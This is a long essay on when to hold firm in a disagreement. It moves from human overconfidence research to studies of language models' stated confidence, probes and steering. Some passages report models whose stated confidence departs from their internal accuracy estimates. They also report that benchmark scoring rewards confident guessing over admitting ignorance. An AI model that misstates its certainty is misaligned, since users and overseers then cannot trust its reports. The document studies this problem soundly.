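Yaniv's sample question shows why averaging can work so well. A student says that the Suez Canal opened in 1905, and an adviser says 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so they are wrong by 36 and 39 years. Their average, 1867.5, is wrong by only a year and a half, because one guess is too late and the other too early, and the errors nearly cancel. A student who gave the advice Yaniv's typical weight of 0.27 would say about 1885 and be wrong by 16 years. If the adviser had said 1930 instead, both guesses would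 have been too late, and the average would have been wrong by 48.5 years. Choosing the better estimate would then have beaten averaging, if the student could tell which it was.

Simple algebra shows roughly how much better a judge you must be than someone else before keeping your own estimate beats averaging it with theirs. Suppose your errors are independent and neither of you errs in a consistent direction. If the better judge's average squared error is a² and the worse judge's is b², the average of the two estimates has an expected squared error of (a² + b²) / 4, which is less than a² whenever b² is less than 3a². So even if you know you are the better judge, averaging should be more accurate unless the other person's typical error is more than about 1.7 times yours. The case for averaging is stronger still if you are unsure which of you is better.

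Averaging works for estimates on a scale, such as two probabilities, but not for answers like leukaemia and drowning. It also needs errors that don't overlap much, so two people who learned the same mistake from the same book will gain little by combining their estimates.

Yaniv's explanation of egocentric discounting resembles part of Lackey's norm. You know the reasons for your own estimate but not for the adviser's, so your own seems better supported. But *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (Soll and Mannes, 2011) tested this explanation against the rival idea that people think too highly of themselves, and neither adequately explained the results. Participants often averaged two other people's estimates, yet ignored advice when one of the estimates was their own, even with identical feedback about past accuracy.

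### Confidence follows the popular answer

Overconfident people could still use their confidence to decide which answers to defend if it were reliably higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, found that confidence is higher for right answers only on questions that most people answer correctly.

Koriat gave 41 students 105 general-knowledge questions with two possible answers each, and deliberately included many deceptive ones. A clear majority chose the right answer on 35 questions and the wrong answer on 13. The remaining 57 had no clear majority.

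| | Average confidence | Correct answers | Correlation between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people wrong | 69% | 23% | −0.24 |
| No clear majority | 65% | 53% | 0.04 |

On questions that most people answered correctly, the students were slightly underconfident, and the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.47. On deceptive questions, the negative correlation in the table means that the students were surer of their wrong answers than of their right ones. The more knowledgeable half of the group showed the same pattern, so ignorance alone doesn't explain it.

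Koriat argues that people cannot directly tell whether an answer is correct, so they rely on cues such as how quickly it came to mind. The students chose popular answers faster, whether those answers were right or wrong, and felt surer of answers they had chosen quickly. They also tended to choose the popular answer again when they saw the question a second time. In *The self-consistency model of subjective confidence*, Koriat (2012) proposes that people draw on a largely shared set of considerations, and feel confident when most of the ones that come to mind favor the same answer. An answer that one person feels sure of is therefore likely to be popular. When the popular answer is right, as it usually is, people's confidence makes it seem as if they can recognize the truth.

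If two of these students disagree about a deceptive question, one of them must be right, and that student will probably be the less confident of the two. If both follow a norm that permits firmness when confidence is high, the student who is wrong has more permission to hold firm. Asking more people makes things worse, because most will back the wrong answer. So Koriat's result is also a problem for conciliatory norms, which here would have the student who is right give way to the crowd.

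Across all 105 questions, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was still positive, at 0.24, even though Koriat had deliberately included many misleading questions. Confidence is therefore some evidence that an answer is right, but the person relying on it usually can't tell whether a question is misleading.

### A standard and a guide

A defender of Lackey's norm can reply that it requires justified confidence. The people who bet on their answers about causes of death misapplied the norm, because their confidence wasn't justified. A norm isn't false just because people misapply it, any more than arithmetic is false because people make mistakes in it.

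The critic replies that you can only go by how sure you feel, and that you judge whether the feeling is justified with the same mind that produced it. Whatever the norm requires, in practice people will hold firm when they feel certain, and they will often be wrong.

A norm can serve as a standard or as a guide. A standard determines which conduct was correct, whether or not the agent could have known it at the time. A guide is something the agent can follow with the information available. "Buy the shares that will go up" is a good standard for judging an investor's year but useless as advice. Ethicists have long relied on this distinction. In 1971, Eugene Bales argued that utilitarianism could be a correct account of what makes actions right without being a procedure for making decisions.

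The overconfidence experiments give little reason to reject Lackey's norm as a standard. It rightly rules out staking money at 50 to 1 on a hunch. Trick questions are harder for it. Someone who thinks about winters and concludes that New York is farther north than Rome has used a cue that generally works, and has arguably not misapplied it. Whether that person's confidence is justified depends on whether the method must be reliable for questions in general or for questions like this one, and epistemologists have never agreed on which questions should count. Koriat (2024) applies philosophical accounts of justification to the psychology of confidence and suggests that confidence tracks the reliability of a choice and not directly its accuracy. If consistent support were enough for justification, the norm would permit people to hold firm on the questions where Koriat's students were most misled.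 A defender of the norm should therefore insist that justification depends on how often the method leads to the truth, and accept that people will often be unable to tell whether their confidence is justified.

"Hold firm when you feel sure" is an unreliable guide. It fails even when people put the odds that they are right at 100 to 1 or a million to one, and on questions where the popular answer is wrong. *Updating false beliefs* (2023) reports that people with high misplaced certainty were less likely than others to revise their false beliefs after corrective feedback, while those with high well-placed certainty were more likely to. The second result offers the norm some support, because it shows that strong certainty needn't make people stubborn. But people can't be expected to tell misplaced certainty from the well-placed kind by how it feels.

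Elga's *On Overrating Oneself... and Knowing It* (2005) starts from psychological evidence that most people think they are better drivers, leaders and friends than they are. Elga argues that people who learn about this bias should lower their opinion of themselves to correct for it, and observes that they generally don't. The same reasoning applies to a disputed answer. Someone who has read Fischhoff and colleagues has evidence that answers given at odds of 100 to 1 are often wrong, which weakens the justification for holding firm at those odds. The standard and the guide then begin to agree, but only because the norm now permits firmness much less often.

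Knowing about the bias is not enough to correct it. Gigerenzer and colleagues warned half of their students about overconfidence, and the warning made no difference. A prize for the best performance made the unwarned students more confident but no more accurate. The students were better at judging their answers in bulk. After each block of 50 questions, they estimated how many they had got right, and on the quiz questions these estimates were off by only about one answer on average. They also expected 7% of their "100% sure" answers to be wrong, and 11% were. So they had some of the information they needed but didn't use it when they judged a single answer.

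That suggests it is better to ask how often you have been right when you felt this confident, and to hold firm only if the record is good enough. This approach is close to rules that tie confidence to expected reliability, and it suits Christensen's version of the argument better than Lackey's, because confidence is no longer the justification for holding firm. Some people can already follow it. Plous (1993), in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, cites evidence that expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and US weather forecasters show little or no overconfidence, and all of them regularly find out whether they were right. For everyone else, splitting the difference has the advantage of not requiring them to assess their own confidence. A student who averaged every date with the adviser's would sometimes have made a good estimate worse, but would have come closer to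 Yaniv's best weight than the typical student, who decided case by case.

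## What a model's stated confidence reports

When you ask a chatbot how sure it is of an answer, its reply is also generated text and need not reflect how likely the answer is to be right. The most direct test so far, from June 2026, suggests that stated confidence is more closely related to whether the model is ready to stand by its answer than to whether the answer is correct.

### Calibration research from 2022 to 2025

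In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in the right format. But companies turn such models into chatbots through post-training, which often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model was well calibrated before post-training and less so afterwards. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude on three sets of questions. They found that the models' stated confidence was typically better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with about half the calibration error.

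Later work complicated both findings. Post-training doesn't always harm calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral 7B, and only the one further trained on pairs of better and worse answers was badly calibrated. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that post-training improved both calibration and discrimination in Qwen3 models of every size. Researchers can also repair much of the damage. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a method that reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 21% to 7% by using a small pre-trained model as a reference.

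How well stated confidence matched accuracy depended heavily on how hard the questions were. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five small models on MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question. The models were right 16% to 29% of the time, but their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than that. On easier tests, stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token probabilities and sometimes worse.

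Models may give confident wrong answers partly because of how developers grade them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore one that admits ignorance. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50%. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks. Their argument is about whether a model answers at all, but a model that has learned to always answer may well sound sure of itself too.

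### The commit-or-abstain experiment

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) adapted a design from animal research in which a rodent chooses left or right according to a smell, then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts again.

In the first phase of the language-model version, the model answers a question. In a separate step, it sees the question and its answer and rates how likely the answer is to be correct, using either ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or a number from 0 to 100. Nothing in this phase mentions a later decision.

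In the second phase, the model receives the question and its answer again, but not its rating. It can commit, which sends the answer to a fictitious user, or abstain, which replaces the answer with "I don't know". The standard instructions urge caution and warn that some questions have no correct option.

Four of the models answered immediately: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. The other four reasoned first: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 again, in its reasoning mode. All eight took MMLU-Pro and a four-option version of SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. The reasoning models also answered difficult questions from SuperGPQA, which covers graduate-level subjects, and Humanity's Last Exam, where they had to write their own answers to expert questions.

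Kumaran then compared how well each confidence signal predicted two things, whether the answer was right and whether the model would later abstain:

gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

The first term is the chance that an answer the model later committed to had higher confidence than one it later withheld. A positive gap means that the signal predicts the model's decision better than it predicts the truth. Qwen 3 without reasoning shows the contrast clearly on SimpleQA:

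| Confidence signal | AUROC for correctness | AUROC for abstention | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, from 0 to 100 | 0.63 | 0.88 | +0.25 |
| Token probability | 0.73 | 0.67 | −0.06 |

Across the four models that answered immediately and their two benchmarks, token probability had an AUROC for correctness of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with about 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. With the ten labels, stated confidence had a positive gap in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, from 0.05 to 0.26. The gap for token probability averaged close to zero, though it reached 0.14 for Gemma 3 on SimpleQA. Among the reasoning models, stated confidence had a positive gap in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of 0.16.

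The cautious instructions don't explain the result. When Kumaran removed the warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA questions fell from 72% to 35%, but the gap remained.

These results can be reconciled with those of Tian and colleagues, who found stated confidence the better signal but measured calibration, whereas AUROC measures discrimination. Kumaran also rescaled the token probabilities using a separate set of questions, because the raw ones were far too extreme. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, the rescaling would turn a 99.9% preference between two options into about 84%. Raw token probabilities can therefore be badly calibrated and still rank a model's answers better than its stated confidence does.

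### Whether the gap could come from an honest signal

A positive gap doesn't by itself show that stated confidence measures anything other than correctness. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model rates 100 answers at 60% and another 100 at 90%, and withholds every answer rated below 75%. Its ratings predict abstention perfectly (AUROC 1) but correctness less well (AUROC 0.70), because some answers rated 90% are wrong and many rated 60% are right. The gap is 0.30, larger than any in the experiment under the standard instructions, even though the ratings are honest estimates of correctness.

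To rule out this explanation, Kumaran used token probability as a stand-in for the model's evidence about the answer. Kumaran used a regression to predict each stated rating from the token probability, then subtracted the predicted rating from the actual one. The difference, called the residual, shows whether the model's stated confidence was higher or lower than its token probability would suggest. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual should be random noise and predict nothing.

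The part of the ten-label ratings that token probability didn't explain still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49. For Gemma 4 on SimpleQA, the figures were 0.77 and 0.41. So when Gemma 4 rated its confidence higher than its token probabilities suggested, it was more likely to answer and slightly less likely to be right. When Kumaran instead removed from token probability what it shared with the ratings, the remainder still predicted correctness, with a median of 0.69.

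This test is less decisive than it looks. If a model decides whether to abstain by applying a threshold to a noisy estimate of correctness, the noise in its rating will also affect that decision, so the residual will predict abstention without predicting correctness. But the model didn't see its rating in the second phase, so the same noise would have to arise again from the same question and answer. That would make it a stable tendency to favour some answers for reasons unrelated to their truth, which is as bad for a norm about holding firm as a separate readiness to commit.

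The test also depends on how well token probability captures the evidence. It does this poorly for reasoning models, which have often settled on one option by the time they write their answer and so give that option nearly all the probability. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did in four of the seven combinations for which Kumaran had both measures. The argument that stated confidence contains something besides evidence is therefore strongest for models that answer immediately.

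### Mechanisms behind inflated confidence

Kumaran also examined the hidden states of Gemma 4 just after it answered a SimpleQA question and before it saw the instructions about abstaining. A probe trained on these states predicted later abstention with an AUROC of 0.94, but a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. The two probes used nearly unrelated patterns. Gemma 3 gave similar results. At the end of the question, before the model saw the options, the abstention probe reached only 0.68, so most of the signal appeared later.

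Kumaran then tested whether the internal state behind stated confidence could affect the model's decision to commit to an answer or abstain. He averaged Gemma 4's hidden states separately for answers with high and low ratings, then took the difference to get a direction, which is a pattern of changes across thousands of internal numbers. After removing the part that overlapped with the direction for token probability, he steered the model by adding the rest to its hidden state as it made the decision. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 abstained on only 15% of questions to begin with. Steering along the token-probability direction also changed how often it abstained, so the decision seems to use both kinds of information. Kumaran didn't run this test on Gemma 3 because its two directions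 overlapped too much to separate.

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) investigated why models don't report the information they contain about whether their answers are correct. They studied versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters, training one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts and another to predict its stated confidence. Both probes worked reasonably well, but in the Qwen model the two probes' directions were almost orthogonal, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (identical directions would score 1, and unrelated ones 0). The model's stated confidence could therefore rise without any change in its internal estimate of accuracy.

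Miao and Ungar then used the first probe to set the model's stated confidence, which reduced Mistral's ECE on maths problems from 0.35 to 0.03. They conclude that the model has the information but fails to report it. Their evidence supports this for small models, but they asked for confidence before the model solved the problem, whereas Kumaran asked afterwards. With a single prompt for a rating and a solution, the directions for confidence and accuracy pointed opposite ways.

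*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) found a similar mismatch in Gemma 3 4B. The model gave near-maximum confidence to 98% of its trivia answers, and its ratings hardly separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.55). Probes of its hidden states separated them better, with an AUROC as high as 0.84.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that inflate its confidence ratings. They took wrong answers from Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, each with 3 billion parameters, replaced each answer with the correct one, and asked for a new rating. Sometimes the model gave the correct answer a much lower rating than its own wrong answer. They traced the inflated confidence in these cases to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Adjusting ten of them reduced expected calibration error on a set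 of factual questions from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama.

ECE can fall without the ratings becoming more informative, since lowering them all to the model's average accuracy would reduce it. But training can also make the ratings more informative. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training cut the amount by which Llama 3 8B's stated confidence exceeded its accuracy from 52 points to 5, largely by moving wrong answers from high ratings to low ones.

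A model's stated confidence also depends on how the model is asked to answer. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and it isn't in the white one. The model can't tell whether the pencil is in the blue box, so it should express uncertainty. In puzzles like this, it wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it could use words like "might", 27% when it could say "I don't know", and 80% when it had to give a score from 1 to 5.

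Mazzaccara and colleagues found that the model expressed certainty by default and that a small group of internal features made it express uncertainty. Strengthening 20 of these features corrected 32 of the 34 errors in words but only one of the 241 errors in scores. At least in this model, a numerical rating is a poor guide even to the uncertainty the model can express in a sentence.

### Whether relying on stated confidence is circular

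Lackey's norm permits an agent to hold firm when its confidence is high and justified. If a model's stated confidence partly expresses its readiness to stand by an answer, using that part to justify standing by the answer would be circular.

Readiness can still be evidence if a model is readier to stand by right answers than wrong ones, as the models in Kumaran's experiment were. They abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones in all 24 combinations of model and benchmark, by between 3 and 26 percentage points. The table gives some examples. Its last column, calculated from the others, gives the accuracy of the answers each model kept.

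| Model and benchmark | All answers correct | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld | Kept answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 64% | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| Gemma 4, SimpleQA | 58% | 14% | 17% | 59% |
| GPT-oss-120B, MMLU-Pro | 86% | 3% | 29% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Humanity's Last Exam | 32% | 7% | 23% | 36% |

The charge of circularity is therefore only partly right. A model's decision to commit to an answer is evidence that the answer is correct, though usually weak evidence. Gemma 4's decisions were almost useless as evidence on SimpleQA. GPT-4o's were much more useful, but it withheld nearly two-thirds of its right answers.

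Even the answers GPT-4o kept would be hard to defend in a dispute. If users are ten times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one, as in the earlier example, an objection reduces an 80% chance of being right to 29%, so the model should give up the claim or check it. This is an extrapolation, because the models in Kumaran's experiment only decided whether to show an answer, and no user objected to one.

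A defender of the norm could reply that people may be no better, but that would not make a model's stated confidence any more reliable. Human confidence also depends on cues other than the truth, as Koriat's deceptive questions showed, and Kumaran notes that studies of people have rarely tested whether confidence predicts their later decisions better than it predicts correctness.

A better defence is that the stated confidence of some newer models is much more accurate, at least on easier questions. Gemini 3 Flash had an ECE of 0.02 on SimpleQA and 0.01 on MMLU-Pro, with small gaps of about 0.04 and 0.05. But its ECE on Humanity's Last Exam was 0.48, so its good calibration on ordinary questions didn't extend to very hard ones.

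*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports even better discrimination on 99 trivia questions. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.96 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 5. Since AUROC can't exceed 1, stated confidence this accurate could predict a model's decisions only slightly better than it predicts whether its answers are right, and the worry about circularity would mostly disappear.

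But the two models made only nine and eight mistakes, too few for a precise estimate. The ratings also depended on wording. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the confidence question without changing its meaning, 4% to 9% of the ratings for the same answers crossed an 80% threshold. A model that used that threshold to decide when to hold firm would defend or give up some answers depending on the wording of the question.

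## Fluency, familiarity and consistency as sources of a model's confidence

If a model's stated confidence partly expresses its readiness to stand by an answer, that readiness most likely comes from common wording, a familiar subject or a habit of giving the same answer every time. None of these guarantees that the answer is right. Training a model to predict its own accuracy helps a great deal, but on topics far from the training questions, its predictions mostly reflect how consistent its answers are.

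### Training models to predict their own accuracy

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models, from Llama 2 to Qwen3.5, to predict how well they would do on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The models had to answer without reasoning first.

The researchers split each set of questions by topic instead of at random to see whether the training carried over to new topics. In medicine, they trained the models on fields such as surgery and pharmacology and tested them on ophthalmology, physiology and skin diseases. They chose splits where the models were about equally accurate on the training and test topics, so that harder test topics couldn't explain a difference.

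For each question, they computed two numbers from the probabilities that a model gave to the options. Accuracy was the probability of the correct option. Answer consistency was:

consistency = 1 − H(p) / log M

Here M is the number of options and H(p) is the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, which is larger when they are spread more evenly. Consistency is 0 when every option is equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. The formula doesn't use the correct answer.

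Yax and colleagues then attached a probe to the final hidden state of a copy of each model. They trained the probe and a small set of added weights to predict the original model's accuracy on a question before the original answered. The copy could no longer answer questions itself, so the training produced a separate predictor of the original model's accuracy rather than a chatbot that was better at judging its own answers.

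Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy on the test topics. After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73, and every model improved on every set of questions. Some of this gain may come from using a probe instead of a stated number, but an untrained probe would have been a useless baseline because its output is arbitrary.

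The predictions followed different things on different subjects. These are the correlations for Qwen3.5-9B, one of the newest models in the group:

| Test questions | Trained confidence and consistency | Trained confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.99 |

On medical questions, the trained confidence was about right when the model consistently chose the correct option, but far too high on many questions where it consistently chose a wrong one. The confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing among four options, although the model was right much less often than that on many questions.

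Arithmetic seems to have gone better because its test questions were similar to the training questions. The test topic was easy multiplication, and the training set included easy addition, easy subtraction and harder multiplication. When Yax and colleagues tested arithmetic-trained models on medicine or academic subjects, the trained confidence followed consistency again. They also measured how much each of 38,581 test questions differed in meaning from the nearest training questions. The more a question differed, the more the trained confidence resembled consistency instead of accuracy (r = 0.49).

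The probe read the final hidden state, from which the model computes its option probabilities, so it could have copied the consistency from there. Yax and colleagues therefore retrained everything with the probe halfway through the network. In medicine, trained confidence still correlated more strongly with consistency (0.88) than with accuracy (0.76). In arithmetic, the close match with accuracy disappeared, and the correlations were 0.86 for accuracy and 0.88 for consistency.

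The paper concludes that the models learned two separate skills. Early in training, they learned to detect how concentrated their own answers are, which they could do on any topic. They also learned to remember how well they do on particular kinds of question, which an outside observer could learn by watching them. Only the second skill tracked accuracy closely, and it didn't transfer to other kinds of question.

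### Consistent wrong answers

A model can be highly consistent and still be wrong. For example, on a question with four options, it might assign 94% probability to a wrong answer and 2% to each of the others.

H(p) = −0.94 ln 0.94 − 3 × 0.02 ln 0.02 ≈ 0.058 + 0.235 = 0.293

consistency = 1 − 0.293 / 1.386 ≈ 0.79

The accuracy is 0.02 because that is the probability on the correct option. If the 94% were on the correct option instead, the accuracy would be 0.94, but the consistency would still be 0.79. A model that used consistency as its confidence would be 77 points too high in the first case and 15 points too low in the second, and it could not distinguish the two cases from its own probabilities.

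In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in a model's judgments about real questions. A feeling of knowing is the sense that you could answer a question, before you have tried. They measured the model's equivalent by asking it whether it could answer a question correctly and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They had trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B, a model released in 2024, to make such judgments.

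They sampled 16 answers to each of 5,000 trivia questions and kept the 1,149 questions on which all 16 answers were wrong. A score that tracked only correctness should have been low on all of them. Instead it rose with the share of the 16 samples that gave the most common wrong answer:

| Share giving the most common wrong answer | Questions | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 840 | 0.41 |
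| 0.2 to 0.4 | 178 | 0.49 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 71 | 0.57 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 29 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 31 | 0.81 |

The overall relationship was weak (rank correlation 0.24), and the last row rests on only 31 questions. Fu and colleagues also didn't run the test on an untrained version of the model, so they don't know whether their training produced the effect. Most of the errors were scattered, and the model was rightly less sure of those. But if a norm lets the model hold firm when its confidence is high, the errors it holds firm on would mainly be those in the last row.

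Newer models also make errors of this kind. Meyer and colleagues drew three extra answers to each trivia question from two models. One model made nine errors, and in four of them all three extra answers supported the original mistake. The same happened in two of the other model's eight errors. In these cases, asking the model again would seem to confirm the mistake.

### Token probability and common wording

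Language models learn to predict text, so they give high probability to wording that was common in their training data. This favours true answers as long as people mostly write true things, but it also favours popular falsehoods, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains.

The token probability of an answer also depends on its wording, so "London" and "It's London" can receive different probabilities. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) gives an example in which replacing "devoted" with "dedicated" in a correct answer raised its probability from 0.04 to 0.94.

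The remedy in that paper was to generate paraphrases by translating each answer into another language and back, then add up their probabilities. Suppose a model gives 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 to three phrasings of the right answer and 0.25 to a wrong one. No single phrasing has more than 0.30, but the right answer has 0.75 in total. Adding up the probabilities corrects for their being split across phrasings but not for misconceptions, because a popular falsehood also has many phrasings.

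A model's stated confidence reflects more than this kind of fluency. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) intervened on hidden states to find out when models form the number they later report. They found that a model gathers the information from the words of its answer, stores it just after the answer, and retrieves it when asked for a rating. The stored information explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token probability didn't, and they interpret it as a richer evaluation of the answer's quality.

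This is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that a model sounds sure only because its sentence was easy to produce. But a richer evaluation isn't necessarily more accurate. In Kumaran's later experiment on committing and abstaining, calibrated token probability was the signal more closely tied to correctness.

### Familiar names

Models also have internal signals for whether they recognise a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for these signals in Gemma 2 and reproduced their findings in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

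They then used sparse autoencoders, a tool that breaks a model's hidden state into separate features that are often easier to interpret. Some features were active almost exclusively on known names and others on unknown ones, whatever the type of name. For example, a feature for known names was active on the film *12 Angry Men*, and one for unknown names was active on the nonexistent *20 Angry Men*.

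Ferrando and colleagues changed the models' answers by strengthening these features. Gemma 2 2B originally said it didn't have the information when asked for the birth date of a player called Wilson Brown. With the known-name feature strengthened, it called him a professional baseball player and gave a date. This example is not typical, because strengthening that feature reduced refusals only slightly on average. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the same model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and even refuse to give LeBron James's birthplace. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter version and in Llama.

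Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, appears to decline questions by default. Features that represent being unable to answer start out active, and features for familiar people or topics suppress them. The model answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball because his name triggers this suppression, but it declines to answer about Michael Batkin, an invented person whose name doesn't.

The same mechanism can lead a model to answer when it doesn't know the answer. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Several of the familiar-name features were weakly active, and when researchers suppressed them, the model eventually declined to answer. It seems to have started answering because it recognised Karpathy, even though it didn't know the answer.

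Familiarity still affects refusals in newer models. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) changed a single familiarity direction at one layer of Gemma 4 12B. Pushing it one way raised refusals about well-known names from 24% to 100%, and pushing it the other way cut refusals about unknown names from 73% to zero. On average, however, detectors run after the model had answered predicted mistakes better than familiarity did.

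Related material can also raise a model's confidence when it is false. Fu and colleagues put short passages in front of 1,460 trivia questions, after removing any passage that contained the right answer:

| Passage before the question | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 41% |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.30 | 44% |
| Correct related sentences | 0.68 | 51% |
| Incorrect related sentences | 0.77 | 40% |

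The model was most confident after reading false sentences, when it was least accurate. Unrelated sentences halved its confidence even though its accuracy rose slightly. This violates the second condition drawn from the restaurant cases, that confidence should depend on how reliable the method was.

Added text can also make a model's confidence a better guide to whether it is right. On 440 maths problems, Fu and colleagues showed a model increasing amounts of its own reasoning before asking whether it could solve the problem. The gap between its average confidence on problems it got right and on those it got wrong rose from 0.05 to 0.32. A model that can inspect its working therefore seems able to rely on more than familiarity, though such working is harder to provide for a factual question such as the date of a battle.

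### Familiarity and stable beliefs

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tested how familiarity affects whether a model keeps a true belief. They asked 21 open models whether statements were true, for example that Surat is in India. They then asked again with 100 other statements before the question. Some came from well-known fiction, for example that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. Others used invented names, such as a city called Norminsk in a place called Jamoates.

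After the statements from fiction, the median model stopped accepting 27% of the true statements about cities that it had previously accepted. After the invented ones, the figure was 51% or 53%, depending on how the researchers had built the names. The results for word definitions were similar. None of the added statements had any bearing on where Surat is, so these changes were unjustified.

The experiment varied the familiarity of the added statements, not of the beliefs, so it doesn't directly show that models hold familiar beliefs more firmly. Dies and colleagues found more tentative evidence for that when they used another model to look for common themes in the beliefs that the models gave up. Rare or obscure concepts were a theme for 15 of the 21 models, and technical terms for 12.

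If familiar beliefs are more stable, how firmly a model holds a claim depends partly on how often it has seen that claim. The model would then be likely to keep a misconception that thousands of websites repeat and to give up a correct claim about a rare disease.

### When the cues work

These cues can still be useful. As Yax and colleagues point out, a model that does well on a set of questions does so by consistently choosing the right answers. The more competent the model, the better its consistency predicts whether it is right.

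Familiarity is useful for a similar reason. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorts models' answers by how popular their subject is. It also separates errors that draw on real associations with the subject from errors that have no such link:

| Answer | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Wrong, linked to the subject | 1% | 14% |
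| Wrong, not linked to the subject | 94% | 34% |

A familiar subject makes a correct answer ten times as likely. But among the answers that draw on real associations, 83% are right for the least popular subjects and 79% for the most popular. Familiarity therefore helps to rule out pure invention, but not to tell a remembered fact from a plausible mix-up. The attribution of the paper to Karpathy was probably a mix-up of this kind.

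The size of the benefit also depends on the model. *Beyond Questions* (2026) reports two models' precision, the share of what they produced that was correct, for little-known, middling and well-known subjects. DeepSeek V3.2's precision rose from 37% to 43% to 48% as subjects became better known. Llama 4 Scout's was 46%, 43% and 43%, so its familiarity with a subject would have been no guide to its precision.

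The cues fail most clearly on popular wrong answers. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions and grouped their choices by how well known the chosen name was. Average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 in every group, while accuracy fell from 45% for the least popular choices to 3% for the most popular. When the right answer was "none of the above", the models chose it 11% of the time and chose the most popular name 34% of the time. The 3% accuracy suggests that the popular names in this test were nearly always wrong, so the results don't show how often familiarity misleads models in ordinary use.

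Unfamiliar fields cause a different problem. The model has no experience of its own accuracy there, so its trained confidence falls back on consistency, and because it is less competent, its consistency is a worse guide. Suppose a model is equally consistent in three fields but not equally accurate, and that users are again ten times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one:

| Field | Consistent answers that are right | Right after an objection |
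|---|---|---|
| Well known to the model | 99% | 91% |
| Fairly well known | 90% | 47% |
| Unfamiliar | 50% | 9% |

These figures are invented, but they show that the same level of consistency can justify holding firm in one field and call for giving way in another. The rows differ in how accurate the model is in each field, which can't be inferred from its consistency on the disputed question.

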